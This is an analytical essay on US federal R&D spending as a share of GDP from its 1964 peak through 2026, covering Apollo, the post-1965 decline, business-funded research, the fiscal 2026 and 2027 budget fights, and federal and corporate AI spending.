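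Without the Moon programme, the federal research share would probably have peaked around 1961. Missile development drove the growth until then. NASA then grew fast enough to keep the total rising while defence research grew more slowly than the economy. The National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics' *Federal funding for R&D, R&D plant, and basic research, by budget function* shows the same shift. Defence fell from 83 percent of federal R&D commitments in fiscal 1958 to 55 percent in fiscal 1964, by which time space had reached 30 percent.

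### What made up the 1964 total

R&D and research plant made up 12.4 percent of all federal spending in fiscal 1964, three times their share in fiscal 1953. The table breaks down the $13.8 billion of R&D outlays that year, using the budget office's figures and GDP for calendar 1964. The shares add up to 2.02 percent of GDP, slightly above the main series' 1.86 percent, because outlays and performer-reported spending measure research differently.

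| Purpose | Billion dollars | Percent of the total | Percent of GDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Department | 7.42 | 53.8 | 1.08 |
| Nuclear weapons research | 0.45 | 3.2 | 0.07 |
| NASA | 3.73 | 27.1 | 0.55 |
| Civilian nuclear energy and physics | 0.79 | 5.7 | 0.12 |
| Health | 0.70 | 5.1 | 0.10 |
| Agriculture and natural resources | 0.27 | 2.0 | 0.04 |
| National Science Foundation | 0.15 | 1.1 | 0.02 |
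| Everything else | 0.28 | 2.1 | 0.04 |

Defence and NASA together account for 84 percent of federal R&D spending. The table splits the Atomic Energy Commission's $1.24 billion between weapons and civilian work, so the agency's role looks smaller in either row than it would in a count by agency. Health research was growing quickly but still took only about 0.1 percent of GDP.

Most of the money went to development. In fiscal 1960, research made up 25 percent of federal R&D and development 75 percent, according to the 1973 study by the Aerospace Industries Association. By fiscal 1965 the split was 34 to 66. Federal R&D was 1.78 percent of GDP in 1965, so at those proportions research, basic and applied together, was about 0.6 percent of GDP and development about 1.2 percent.

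The association also split R&D another way, between work that adds to general technical knowledge and work on a particular system, such as a missile or spacecraft. It classed 62 percent of federal R&D commitments in 1965 as systems work. This estimate is rough because it relies on approximate percentages for each agency, based on unofficial agency data. For NASA, the association estimated the general share at 30 percent from an analysis of hearings and counted the rest as systems work. Its members built many of these systems, and it was arguing that the government should spend more on them. Still, by both methods, about two thirds of the money counts as engineering.

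For this reason, some writers think the 1964 peak is a poor benchmark for science funding. Nintil's *US Federal R&D spending decline*, a 2021 essay by José Luis Ricón, leaves out defence and space because that money went largely into highly specific hardware, for reasons peculiar to the Cold War. On the budget office's figures, the remainder was 2.2 billion dollars in fiscal 1964, or 0.32 percent of GDP. Returning science to its historical level of support would therefore mean a target far below 1.86 percent.

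The objection is weaker when the question is how much a government can afford. Ricón accepts this, since the economy did carry the full cost and a government could spend a similar amount on something else. A forecaster estimating what taxpayers have paid for new technology can reasonably include the rockets. But the 1.86 percent was spread across many projects, from missiles and spacecraft to cancer research and crop science. Many agencies ran them, with separate supporters in Congress, so the figure is not evidence that a government has ever spent that much on one project.

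### Apollo and NASA as shares of GDP

Apollo, the Moon-landing programme, was the largest civilian project in the portfolio. Accounts usually put its peak spending at about 0.4 percent of GDP. Some give figures of up to 0.8 percent, but those cover all of NASA, including scientific satellites, planetary probes and aircraft research.

NASA's spending on R&D and research plant peaked at $5.93 billion in fiscal 1966, according to the Aerospace Industries Association. About a tenth of that was for plant. The spending's share of GDP depends on whether plant is included and which estimate of GDP is used.

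| NASA spending in fiscal 1966 | Size of the economy | Percent |
|---|---|---|
| R&D only, 5.35 billion dollars | Calendar 1966 GDP, current estimate | 0.66 |
| R&D and plant, 5.93 billion dollars | Calendar 1966 GDP, current estimate | 0.73 |
| R&D and plant, 5.93 billion dollars | Fiscal 1966 GDP, current estimate | 0.76 |
| R&D and plant, 5.93 billion dollars | Fiscal 1966 gross national product, 1973 estimate | 0.83 |

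The fiscal-year rows use the average of the two calendar years that fiscal 1966 spans. "Up to 0.8 percent" therefore fairly describes NASA's peak in the statistics of the time, but about 0.75 percent is more accurate with current GDP figures.

By the usual accounts, Apollo's appropriation peaked in the same year at just under 3 billion dollars, half of NASA's spending. That was 0.36 percent of GDP for calendar 1966, or 0.38 percent for fiscal 1966. The full cost was somewhat higher, though no more than NASA's total, because the appropriation leaves out some costs that NASA budgeted separately, including staff and buildings that Apollo shared with other programmes.

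Apollo spending reached 0.4 percent of GDP in its peak year, about the same share as the Manhattan Project in its peak year. NASA's spending, including plant, rose from 0.13 percent of GDP in fiscal 1961 to 0.73 percent in fiscal 1966.

These peaks came two years after the peak in the federal research share, which had already fallen to 1.74 percent by 1966. In fiscal 1964 NASA's spending, including plant, was 0.61 percent of GDP. That figure is the right one for calculating how much of the 1964 total went to space, rather than the better-known figure from 1966.

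### Did federal research grow twentyfold?

In a passage that Nintil quotes, the economists Jonathan Gruber and Simon Johnson write that federal research funding "increased twentyfold" between 1940 and 1964. They do not say in the passage whether they mean dollars, inflation-adjusted dollars or a share of GDP, and the claim would mean something very different in each case.

In current dollars, federal research spending rose from just under $70 million to $12.7 billion, or more than 180-fold. Prices across the economy rose by a factor of about 2.2 over those years, so the increase after inflation was roughly 80-fold. As a share of GDP, it grew about 27-fold, from just under 0.07 percent to 1.86 percent.

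None of these increases is twentyfold. The rise in the share of GDP comes closest, and rounding may explain the difference, since an increase from 0.1 to 2 percent would be exactly twentyfold. The twentyfold figure could also refer to research as a share of the federal budget. That share rose about seventeenfold, from 0.7 percent of about 9.5 billion dollars in 1940 to 12.4 percent in fiscal 1964, although the later percentage includes plant.

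The claim is therefore roughly right for federal research spending as a share of GDP, though it slightly understates the growth. In dollars, it is too low by a factor of nine. Any multiple measured from 1940 also looks dramatic because the government paid for so little research that year. From 1953 to 1964, federal research spending as a share of GDP grew only 2.6 times.

### How much of the increase went into pay

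A higher research budget does not buy proportionally more research if it also raises scientists' pay. Training a physicist or an electrical engineer takes years, so people in other professions cannot quickly switch when pay rises. When the government suddenly wants more research, it must at first compete for people who mostly already have research jobs.

Goolsbee (1998), in *Does Government R&D Policy Mainly Benefit Scientists and Engineers?*, compared scientists' and engineers' pay with changes in federal R&D spending, using the Current Population Survey, a large household survey of Americans' jobs and earnings. Pay rose significantly when spending rose, especially in occupations close to defence, such as physics and aeronautical engineering. Forbes ASAP's *Rerouting the Pork Barrel* (1999) adds that his data ran from 1968 to 1994, and that mechanical, metallurgical and electrical engineers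 also gained, while mining, civil, industrial and chemical engineers, who did little defence work, did not. This pattern makes it less likely that a general rise in engineers' pay explains the result.

Goolsbee concluded that, because of the higher wages, the usual estimates of how well R&D policy works may be 30 to 50 percent too high. If an increase in federal spending appears to have produced 100 million dollars' worth of additional research, the true figure would be 77 million if the estimate is 30 percent too high and 67 million if it is 50 percent too high. About a quarter to a third of the apparent gain, rather than 30 to 50 percent, is therefore a higher price for the same work. Forbes ASAP reported that most of the money went to higher salaries, but Goolsbee's own summary refers only to "a significant fraction".

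His data start four years after the peak, so they do not cover the build-up. The effect could have been stronger in the late 1950s, when spending was growing faster. But the supply of scientists did respond in time. The Aerospace Industries Association noted that the number of natural science and engineering graduates rose significantly between 1955 and 1960, then levelled off after 1965.

Goolsbee also argued that federal money crowds out private invention, because companies without government contracts have to pay the higher wages as well. A computer manufacturer, for instance, must match what a missile contractor offers an electrical engineer. Fieldhouse and Mertens reached a more favourable result with a different method. They took the changes in appropriations that had not been responses to the business cycle and divided each by the existing stock of government R&D capital, which is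 the accumulated value of past research after depreciation. They then estimated a separate equation for every quarter up to 15 years after the change. In simplified form, it is:

outcome after h quarters = constant + γₕ × (change in appropriations ÷ R&D capital) + controls + error

The coefficient γₕ measures how far an outcome, such as productivity or private research spending, moves in the h quarters after Congress changes the budget. The controls include earlier productivity, the use of industrial capacity and stock market returns, which might predict later innovation even if federal research did not change.

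Private R&D spending rose after increases in both defence and civilian appropriations. The civilian effect was small, while the defence effect was larger but later reversed. This does not directly contradict Goolsbee, since companies can spend more on research by paying the same staff more. But civilian increases also led to more researchers, science and engineering doctorates, and patents. Higher wages alone would not produce those results, so at least part of the civilian money bought additional research.

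An increase in civilian R&D spending large enough to raise government R&D capital by 1 percent eventually raised business productivity by about 0.2 percent, with the clearest gains after 8 to 15 years. Fieldhouse and Mertens found no lasting effect from defence increases. They suggest that secrecy and the emphasis on development may limit the benefits to other industries, or that those benefits may take longer than 15 years to appear. Defence R&D, for which they found no lasting productivity gain, made up 57 percent of federal R&D outlays at the peak in fiscal 1964.

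Federal R&D spending grew nearly fourfold between 1953 and 1964 after adjusting for general inflation. If scientists' pay rose faster than other prices, the amount of research grew less than spending did.

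## The decline from 1965 to 2019

After the 1964 peak, the federal research share fell in each of the next fourteen years. In the main series of the National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics (NCSES), it dropped from 1.86 percent of GDP in 1964 to 1.40 percent in 1970 and 1.04 percent in 1978 and 1979. A military build-up raised it to 1.21 percent in 1985 and 1987. It then fell to 0.66 percent in 2000, rose to 0.87 percent in 2009 and fell again to 0.62 percent in 2017, below its 1953 level of 0.71 percent. In 2019 it was 0.63 percent.

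### Slow growth in a faster-growing economy

Federal R&D spending grew between 1964 and 2023, but its share of GDP fell by two thirds because GDP grew faster. In 2017 dollars, spending rose by a factor of 1.8, from $78.4 billion to $141.0 billion, according to NCSES's *U.S. R&D expenditures, by source of funds and performing sector*. Real GDP grew by a factor of 5.4 over the same years.

After inflation, federal research spending grew by about 1.0 percent a year and the economy by 2.9 percent. If the 1964 research budget had only kept pace with inflation, it would have been 0.35 percent of GDP in 2023.

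The growth was very uneven, as the table shows.

| Period | Federal research share (percent of GDP) | Change in real federal R&D | Change in real GDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1964 to 1975 | 1.86 to 1.10 | −15% | +44% |
| 1975 to 1987 | 1.10 to 1.21 | +65% | +51% |
| 1987 to 2000 | 1.21 to 0.66 | −16% | +54% |
| 2000 to 2009 | 0.66 to 0.87 | +54% | +16% |
| 2009 to 2017 | 0.87 to 0.62 | −14% | +20% |
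| 2017 to 2023 | 0.62 to 0.62 | +15% | +16% |

Real spending fell in three of these periods, each time after a build-up ended. The cuts were fairly small, around 15 percent over roughly a decade. Spending fell as a share of GDP mostly because the economy grew.

Real spending did not surpass its 1966 high until 1983. Rowberg dates the recovery to the 1990s, probably because he adjusts for inflation differently. His figures imply that prices rose about 3.5-fold between 1966 and 1986, while the GDP price index that NCSES uses rose about threefold.

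### Apollo, Vietnam and the new entitlements

Rowberg attributes the fall after 1964 to a sharp drop in Apollo's funding after 1966, the rising cost of the Vietnam War, and the start of large entitlement programmes. The main programmes were Medicare, the public health insurance for older people, and Medicaid, its equivalent for people on low incomes.

The decline began with defence research, where outlays fell by 10 percent in fiscal 1965, from $7.9 billion to $7.1 billion, according to the *Summary of Outlays for the Conduct of Research and Development*. This may be because the first long-range missiles were already in service, so the most expensive part of their development was over. Apollo cannot explain the start of the decline, because its budget was still growing in 1965.

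Defence also contributed more than space to the fall over the rest of the decade. Agencies' R&D commitments fell from 2.08 percent of GDP in fiscal 1964 to 1.43 percent in fiscal 1970, based on NCSES's *Federal funding for R&D and R&D plant, by budget function*. Defence fell by 0.40 percentage points and space by 0.28, while everything else rose slightly. In dollars, defence R&D commitments grew slightly, from $7.8 billion in 1964 to $8.0 billion in 1970, but the economy grew by 57 percent in current dollars.

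The budget figures support Rowberg's point about competing demands. Between fiscal 1964 and 1970, total federal outlays grew by about two thirds, but R&D outlays grew by only a tenth. Most of the additional money went to the war and the new programmes.

### The energy and defence build-ups, 1973 to 1987

In 1973 Arab oil producers cut off exports to the United States, and the government responded by raising funding for energy R&D from $630 million in fiscal 1973 to $3.5 billion in fiscal 1979, or from 0.04 to 0.13 percent of GDP. The "war on cancer", which began in 1971, also increased health research.

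Rowberg describes these programmes as a return to growth, which is true of real spending after 1975, but federal research spending kept falling as a share of GDP until 1978. Energy research slowed the decline but didn't stop it, because defence and space spending were still shrinking relative to the economy.

The military build-up that began late in the Carter administration reversed the trend. President Reagan continued it with more emphasis on advanced technology, and defence R&D rose from $14.9 billion in fiscal 1980 to $39.2 billion in fiscal 1987, or from 0.52 to 0.81 percent of GDP. His administration also cut civilian research that it thought companies should pay for. The largest cut was to energy research, which fell from $3.6 billion to $2.1 billion.

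Even this build-up raised federal research spending only from 1.04 to 1.21 percent of GDP, reversing about a fifth of the decline since 1964.

### The end of the Cold War

The next decline began before the Cold War ended. Defence R&D stopped growing in fiscal 1988, at around $40 billion a year, and total federal R&D had fallen to 1.07 percent of GDP by 1989, the year the Berlin Wall came down. The case for new weapons weakened further after the Soviet Union collapsed in 1991. Defence R&D was $42.6 billion in fiscal 2000, barely more in current dollars than twelve years earlier. Its share of GDP had halved since 1987, which accounts for nearly all of the fall in the total federal R&D share over those years.

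Budget politics affected federal R&D less than many scientists feared. In 1997 Congress and President Clinton agreed to limit discretionary spending, the part of the budget that Congress sets each year, through 2002. Research funding would have shrunk after inflation if it had kept the same proportion of that spending. But Congress repeatedly gave R&D more than its budget plans had projected, and Rowberg notes that research rose from 12.7 to 14.4 percent of domestic discretionary funds in fiscal 1998 alone. Real federal R&D was almost the same in 2000 as in 1997, but its share of GDP fell from 0.75 to 0.66 percent because the economy grew by 14 percent.

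### Recovery and renewed decline, 2000 to 2019

The doubling of the National Institutes of Health budget is the best-known research increase of this period, but defence did more to raise the total. Federal health R&D rose from $13.6 billion in fiscal 1998 to $26.5 billion in fiscal 2003. Defence R&D rose from $42.6 billion to $84.7 billion between fiscal 2000 and 2008, a period that included the wars in Afghanistan and Iraq. The defence increase added 0.16 percentage points of GDP to federal R&D spending, while health added 0.02 points.

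The 2009 high of 0.87 percent is partly due to a change in measurement. The share rose from 0.73 to 0.80 percent in 2008, although agencies' R&D budgets grew by less than 2 percent that year. Most of the increase came from federally funded work that companies reported, which rose from $26.6 billion to $36.4 billion. NCSES's *National Patterns of R&D Resources* (2026) notes that a new survey of companies replaced the old one in 2008. The new survey may have captured more of this work.

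The stimulus act that Congress passed in 2009 to fight the recession added $15.1 billion (about 0.1 percent of GDP) for R&D, including $9.6 billion for health. Researchers spent this money over several years, and federally funded research at universities kept growing until 2011. The recession also raised the 2009 share slightly by shrinking GDP.

From 2009 to 2017 the share fell again, to 0.62 percent. The stimulus money ran out, and the Budget Control Act of 2011 put new caps on discretionary spending, with automatic cuts from 2013. Agencies' R&D budgets fell by 7.5 percent in fiscal 2013, and most of that cut was in defence. However, defence R&D had been falling since fiscal 2011, before the caps took effect, and the military was winding down its operations in Iraq. The caps probably deepened a decline that was already under way.

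The last part of the decline may reflect a change in what the main series counts. Since 2016 it has left out late-stage development in the government's own laboratories, which NCSES puts at $5 billion to $7 billion a year for fiscal 2016 to 2018. With that work included, the share in 2017 would be about 0.65 percent, the same as in 2015.

### What fell

The next table divides federal R&D budgets by purpose, as percentages of calendar-year GDP. It stops at fiscal 2016, the last year for which the budget figures use the broader definition of development. The figures are obligations up to 1977 and budget authority after that, so the totals differ from the main series.

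| Fiscal year | Defence | Space | Health | Other civilian | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1964 | 1.14 | 0.62 | 0.11 | 0.21 | 2.08 |
| 1970 | 0.74 | 0.34 | 0.10 | 0.25 | 1.43 |
| 1978 | 0.55 | 0.12 | 0.13 | 0.30 | 1.10 |
| 1987 | 0.81 | 0.07 | 0.14 | 0.16 | 1.18 |
| 2000 | 0.42 | 0.05 | 0.17 | 0.13 | 0.77 |
| 2009 | 0.59 | 0.05 | 0.28 | 0.16 | 1.08 |
| 2016 | 0.42 | 0.07 | 0.17 | 0.12 | 0.79 |

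Defence and space account for 98 percent of the fall in federal R&D spending as a share of GDP between 1964 and 2016. Spending on health research grew faster than the economy, while spending on the other civilian fields fell by nearly half as a share of GDP.

Development accounts for more than four fifths of the decline between 1970 and 2019. Based on the research totals in NCSES's *U.S. R&D expenditures, by type of R&D and source of funds*, the federal government spent 0.52 percent of GDP on basic and applied research and 0.87 percent on development in 1970. By 2019, research had fallen to 0.40 percent and development to 0.23 percent. These figures slightly overstate the contrast, because the National Institutes of Health reclassified all its development as research in 2000.

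About three quarters of the fall in federal R&D spending as a share of GDP came from R&D performed by companies, which dropped from 1.06 percent of GDP in 1964 to 0.11 percent in 2019. The contracts that shrank were mostly for developing missiles and spacecraft. Federally funded research at universities rose over the same period, from 0.15 to 0.18 percent of GDP.

### Does the decline matter?

In his Nintil essay, Ricón argues that these facts make the decline much less alarming than the headline numbers. He finds that federal R&D excluding defence and space fell by less than half from peak to trough as a share of GDP. The NCSES figures are consistent with this finding. Apart from the stimulus year, this spending peaked at 0.43 percent of GDP in 1978 and fell by about a third, to a low of 0.28 percent in the late 1990s. It hardly declined between 1964, when it was 0.31 percent, and 2016,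 when it was 0.29 percent.

Ricón thinks governments should mainly fund research whose benefits companies cannot capture, and basic science is the clearest case. He expects rockets and weapons to do less for the rest of the economy. He does not claim that the fall was entirely harmless, and he leaves open whether the country needs more military research for its security.

Others think the lost spending had wide benefits. Gruber and Johnson, quoted by Ricón, call the earlier spending's effect on the economy "simply transformational" and estimate that the country now spends about $240 billion a year less than it would at the old share of GDP. ITIF's *Federal Support for R&D Continues Its Ignominious Slide* explains how the benefits might spread. Companies underinvest in research because competitors and customers share the gains. Public research can lead companies to spend more on their own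 research by giving them new ideas to develop. ITIF's example is the internet, which created new businesses and made other research easier.

The internet is a good counterexample to Ricón, because it grew out of a network that the Defense Department funded. But that network came from the Pentagon's small research programmes, and most of the lost spending was for developing weapons and spacecraft. ITIF also blames the decline for stagnant productivity growth, but the evidence for that claim is weaker. Fieldhouse and Mertens found lasting productivity gains from civilian research appropriations but none from defence, the largest part of what was lost. Their result supports Ricón's exclusion of space less well, because federal accounts treat space as civilian.

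The two sides therefore disagree about how much a dollar of missile or rocket development did for everyone else. The answer also affects what a return to earlier levels would mean, because much of the 1980s money went to weapons. ITIF calculated that matching the 1980s share would have taken about $100 billion more a year in 2018. If the government had put all of that into civilian research outside space, spending on that research would have reached nearly 0.8 percent of GDP, almost twice its 1978 level.

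### The growth of business-funded research

Companies funded 75 percent of American R&D in 2022, up from 31 percent in 1964, according to NCSES. The R&D they fund overtook federally funded R&D in 1980, and it tripled as a share of GDP after 1964, to 2.56 percent in 2023. A newer edition, NCSES's *U.S. R&D Totaled $937 Billion in 2023* (2026), puts business-funded R&D at 2.54 percent of GDP in 2024. The newest figures are not fully comparable with older ones because some companies have stopped counting spending that does not meet the definition of R&D.

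Business funding made up for little of the federal decline. Between 1964 and 1979, federally funded R&D fell by 0.82 percentage points of GDP, while business-funded R&D rose by only 0.13 points. Total American R&D fell from 2.79 to 2.11 percent of GDP and did not pass its 1964 level until 2017. If federal contracts had been crowding out private research on a large scale, as Goolsbee's argument might suggest, companies should have expanded their research faster once the contracts shrank. This is only a rough test, because the 1970s also had two oil shocks and two recessions.

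Companies also fund a different mix of work from the federal government. Between 1970 and 2019, business spending on basic and applied research rose from 0.28 to 0.50 percent of GDP, while business spending on development rose from 0.69 to 1.74 percent. ITIF makes the same point and adds that business investment in research was flat between 2000 and 2014. It has grown since then, and companies paid for more basic and applied research than the federal government in every year from 2014 to 2023.

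Total national R&D spending is therefore a misleading measure of how much a state can direct. The United States spends a larger share of its GDP on R&D than it did in 1964, but the federal government directs less than a fifth of that spending.

### How long the high level lasted

Federal R&D spending was above 1.5 percent of GDP for ten years, from 1959 to 1968, and fell just below that level in 1969. It was above 1 percent for 35 years, from 1956 to 1990. Because spending stayed high for so long, averages over several years are not far below the peak.

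| Length of period | Highest average share of GDP | Years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 1.86% | 1964 |
| 5 years | 1.78% | 1963 to 1967 |
| 10 years | 1.71% | 1959 to 1968 |
| 15 years | 1.60% | 1957 to 1971 |

A government AI programme might well last around five years, including the time to build data centres and then train models in them. For a programme that long, using the five-year average instead of the 1964 peak lowers the ceiling by only about 4 percent.

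Total federal R&D spending stayed high for ten years because new projects replaced old ones, as space replaced missiles after 1961. Agencies committed more than half a percent of GDP to space R&D in only four fiscal years, 1964 to 1967. By 1970, after the Moon landing, the figure had fallen to 0.34 percent. Spending on one large AI programme would have more in common with space R&D spending than with the total.

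### What it took from the federal budget

R&D made up 11.7 percent of all federal outlays at its peak in fiscal 1965. The share stayed above 10 percent for only five years, from fiscal 1963 to 1967. It had fallen to 5.6 percent by 1975 and to 4.1 percent by 2000.

Rowberg reports that R&D was 35 percent of discretionary spending, the money Congress allocates each year, at the 1964 peak. This does not fit the budget tables. R&D outlays were $13.8 billion that year, 11.6 percent of total outlays of about $119 billion. If R&D were 35 percent of discretionary spending, the discretionary total would have been about $39 billion, but defence alone, which is almost entirely discretionary, cost around $55 billion by the usual accounts. Discretionary spending was probably about two thirds of the 1964 budget, which would make R&D about 17 percent of it, still a large share but only half of what Rowberg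 reports.

Federal outlays were about 17 percent of GDP in fiscal 1965 and about 18 percent in fiscal 2000. Research spending fell as a share of GDP because its share of the federal budget fell by almost two thirds. To keep it at its 1965 share of GDP, presidents and Congresses would have had to put it ahead of other spending, raise taxes, or borrow more every year for decades. They did so for only a few years, when missiles and the Moon landing were national priorities.

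## Federal research and private AI investment, 2020 to 2026

Federally funded R&D was about $186 billion in 2024, or 0.63 percent of GDP, according to the latest NCSES estimate. That is about a third of the 1964 share. In 2026, four American technology companies plan to spend roughly 2.3 percent of GDP on data centres and other long-lived assets, a larger share than federal R&D reached at its peak. However, the company figure includes spending on things other than research, and counting only the research portion removes much of the gap.

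### The federal share since 2020

The share has stayed within a narrow range since 2017, apart from a brief rise in the first year of the pandemic. The table compares the main series with the commitments agencies reported, excluding research plant, both as shares of calendar-year GDP.

| Year | Federal funding, main series (billion dollars) | Percent of GDP | Agency obligations (billion dollars) | Percent of GDP |
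|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 135.6 | 0.63 | 142.4 | 0.66 |
| 2020 | 148.0 | 0.69 | 167.4 | 0.78 |
| 2021 | 147.3 | 0.62 | 189.6 | 0.80 |
| 2022 | 164.5 | 0.63 | 190.5 | 0.73 |
| 2023 | about 173 | 0.62 | 186.1 | 0.67 |
| 2024 | about 186 | 0.63 | 194.2 | 0.67 |

The two series diverged during the pandemic. In the main series, federal funding rose by $10 billion in 2020 after inflation. Companies performed about two thirds of the additional work, probably mostly on vaccines and treatments, and their federally funded R&D fell almost to its previous level the next year. In the other series, agencies' commitments kept rising until 2022. They exceeded the main series by $7 billion in 2019 and by $42 billion in 2021.

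The National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics' *Federal obligations for research and development, by type of R&D* includes emergency pandemic money in 2020, 2021 and 2022. This explains why commitments rose, but not why the organizations that did the research reported so much less. Agencies may have recorded whole vaccine contracts as development when they signed them, and the companies may have treated part of the money as sales or done some of the work abroad. A forecaster who used the obligations would conclude that the emergency raised federal research by 0.14 percentage points of GDP, while the main series shows a rise of 0.06 points that lasted a year.

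The revisions so far have been small. The National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics first estimated the 2023 figure at $141.0 billion in 2017 dollars, in *U.S. R&D Totaled $892 Billion in 2022* (2025). A year later it raised the estimate to $141.7 billion, which changed the share of GDP by less than a hundredth of a percentage point.

The 2024 estimate is less certain because it relies heavily on what companies and agencies expected to spend. It shows real federal funding growing by 4.6 percent, the fastest rise since 2020. Work in the government's own laboratories and research centres accounts for almost half of that growth. NCSES switched to a different survey for those laboratories in 2024, so some of the increase may be due to the change in survey.

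### The cuts that Congress rejected

The main series does not yet cover the second Trump administration. Budget authority figures do, but they usually include research plant. In May 2025 the administration asked Congress for deep cuts to civilian research in fiscal 2026, though estimates of their size vary by source.

| Budget authority for R&D and plant (billion dollars) | Fiscal 2024 | Fiscal 2025 | Fiscal 2026 request | Change from 2025 |
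|---|---|---|---|---|
| Congressional Research Service, all money | 202.3 | 192.2 | 181.4 | −6% |
| Congressional Research Service, without the one-off defence money | 202.3 | 192.2 | 144.3 | −25% |
| National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics | 199.3 | 188.6 | 153.7 | −19% |

The first two rows come from the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Research and Development (R&D) Funding* (2026). They differ by the $37.1 billion that the White House expected the Pentagon to receive for R&D from a separate tax and spending law. Congress passed that law in July 2025 through reconciliation, which lets the Senate approve budget bills by simple majority. The third row is a separate count from the National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics' *Federal R&D Funding, by Budget Function* (2026), and its defence figure is higher than the second row's.

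By these three counts, the request would equal 0.45 to 0.56 percent of 2026 GDP if GDP grows by about 5 percent a year from its 2024 level of $29.2 trillion. All three shares would be well below the 2025 level of just over 0.6 percent.

The administration's proposal would also have raised the Defense Department's share of the total from 48 to 62 percent and cut basic research across all agencies by a third, from $44.7 billion to $29.5 billion.

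Congress refused most of this. The next table gives the budgets of the main research agencies. The figures for the three civilian science budgets come from the American Geophysical Union (AGU, 2026), those for the National Institutes of Health from Harvard University's *Congress Moves to Finalize FY26 Appropriations* (2026), and those for defence from the Congressional Research Service.

| Billion dollars | Fiscal 2025 | Requested for 2026 | Enacted for 2026 | Enacted change |
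|---|---|---|---|---|
| National Institutes of Health | 46.8 | 28.4 | 47.2 | +0.9% |
| National Science Foundation | 9.1 | 3.9 | 8.8 | −3.4% |
| NASA science | 7.3 | 3.9 | 7.3 | −1.2% |
| Energy Department, Office of Science | 8.2 | 7.1 | 8.4 | +1.9% |
| Defense Department research, development, test and evaluation | 143.7 | 143.2 | 148.6 | +3.4% |

These budgets do not add up to a research total for fiscal 2026, because they include some spending that is not R&D and the defence row includes late-stage development, which federal statisticians stopped counting in the 2010s. But since the changes are small, the regular appropriations probably left the federal total near its 2025 level, about 0.6 percent of GDP. The one-off defence money could lift it to about 0.7 percent if the Pentagon committed all $37.1 billion in a single year, which is unlikely because the law gives it several years.

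An appropriation does not guarantee that an agency will spend the money on research. The Congressional Research Service warns that grant terminations, frozen funds and staff cuts could affect how agencies use their fiscal 2026 budgets. When funding lapsed in autumn 2025, the Pentagon reportedly used $8 billion of its research money to pay military personnel.

Budget authority and obligations for R&D also diverged in fiscal 2025. Congress had extended funding at the 2024 level, yet reported budget authority fell by 5 percent, while obligations were almost unchanged at $198.7 billion, including R&D plant. The Congressional Research Service could not determine why budget authority fell. Agencies may have moved money from research to other activities in the same accounts, or the 2024 figure may have been unusually high because it included money from earlier years. The second explanation fits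 the nearly flat obligations better. Within obligations, however, basic and applied research fell by $4.3 billion while development rose by $4.1 billion.

### Fiscal 2027 in December 2026

Congress had not settled the fiscal 2027 budget by early December 2026. On 1 September, a month before the fiscal year began, the House gave final approval to a stopgap bill that ran to 11 December (Smith, 2026, *House Clears FY2027 CR, Now to the President*). The bill kept most programmes near their 2026 funding. It also paused a plan to give political appointees control over science grants (Kovac, *House passes stopgap bill that pauses changes to federal science grant-making process*).

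*The Midterms Reset The FY27 Appropriations Endgame* (2026), from the law firm Akin, reported that by late November the House had passed three of the twelve regular spending bills and the Senate none. Democrats had just won control of the next Congress, and some of them wanted to delay the decision until January. *The Topline* (2026), from the law firm Steptoe, described the two parties as hundreds of billions of dollars apart on total spending and a December shutdown as increasingly possible. Akin's *Stuffed Agenda, Unfinished Approps* (2026), dated 3 December, reported that the White House budget office was already preparing for a second stopgap that would last until 31 March.

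The Senate's drafts give some indication of where civilian research funding might end up. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027* gives NASA $24.9 billion, about 2 percent more than in 2026. Defence is harder to predict because the Senate draft moves $69 billion that the administration wanted to obtain through reconciliation into the regular defence budget, so part of any increase in the regular budget would reflect this shift between accounts.

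### What the government spends on AI

No official total covers all federal spending on AI research and computing. The usual figures come from budget requests and announcements and are much rougher than the statistics on research spending.

Civilian agencies budgeted around $2 billion to $3 billion a year for AI in the mid-2020s, according to figures collected by an interagency programme for computing research. The higher end includes projects that use AI as a tool for work in another field. Even $3 billion is only 0.01 percent of GDP.

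Defence figures vary more because the Pentagon has changed the category it reports. It requested $1.8 billion for AI in both fiscal 2024 and fiscal 2025. For fiscal 2026 it requested $13.4 billion for "autonomy and autonomous systems", most of it for drones and other uncrewed vehicles. The newer figure covers aircraft and boats as well as software, and purchases as well as research. It also includes some programmes that existed before the Pentagon grouped them under this heading. The increase is therefore not evidence that military AI research grew sevenfold.

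The Department of Energy owns the government's largest scientific computers. Its three fastest machines of the mid-2020s, Frontier, Aurora and El Capitan, cost roughly $500 million to $600 million each over several years. In November 2025 President Trump signed an executive order creating the Genesis Mission, intended to connect the department's supercomputers, scientific data and AI models in one research platform. The department announced a little over $300 million for it the following month.

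Little of this appears to be additional money. An executive order cannot appropriate funds, and Congress did not expand the department's research budget to match. The Office of Science received only $160 million more for fiscal 2026, and funding for the wider set of energy research accounts the Congressional Research Service tracks fell by $92 million. The clearest exception is the $150 million that the July 2025 law gave the department for scientific AI models. Beyond that, more spending on Genesis mostly means spending less on the department's other work or relabeling computing it already planned to buy.

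Private investment makes the federal AI effort look larger than it is. In October 2025 the Department of Energy announced new AI machines at its laboratories, including one with 100,000 Nvidia chips at Argonne in Illinois. Private partners supply much of the capital and share the computing time. The Argonne machine would probably cost several billion dollars at market prices, so counting it as federal spending could more than double the civilian AI total. The Stargate data-centre project is a more extreme case, because President Trump announced it at the White House in January 2025 but all of the planned $500 billion was to come from private investors.

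A narrow count of federal AI spending comes to about $5 billion a year, or 0.02 percent of GDP. It includes civilian AI research, the Pentagon's older AI figure and a few hundred million dollars a year for laboratory computers. Replacing the older Pentagon figure with the $13.4 billion for autonomy raises the total to around $17 billion, or 0.05 percent. Both counts omit classified programmes, and a large autonomy budget in a later year would quickly change the broader count. On present figures, AI accounts for between a fortieth and a tenth of federal research money, but the higher share includes spending on vehicles that is not research.

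### The companies' capital expenditure

Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned about $725 billion of capital expenditure for 2026, according to a Financial Times count that Tom's Hardware reported in *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026*. In *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, Wachter and Wachter (2026) add up company filings and forecasts differently and get $690 billion for the same four companies, or $755 billion including the software company Oracle.

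| Billion dollars | 2022 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 64 | 83 | 132 | 200 |
| Alphabet | 31 | 53 | 91 | 180 |
| Microsoft | 24 | 44 | 65 | 175 |
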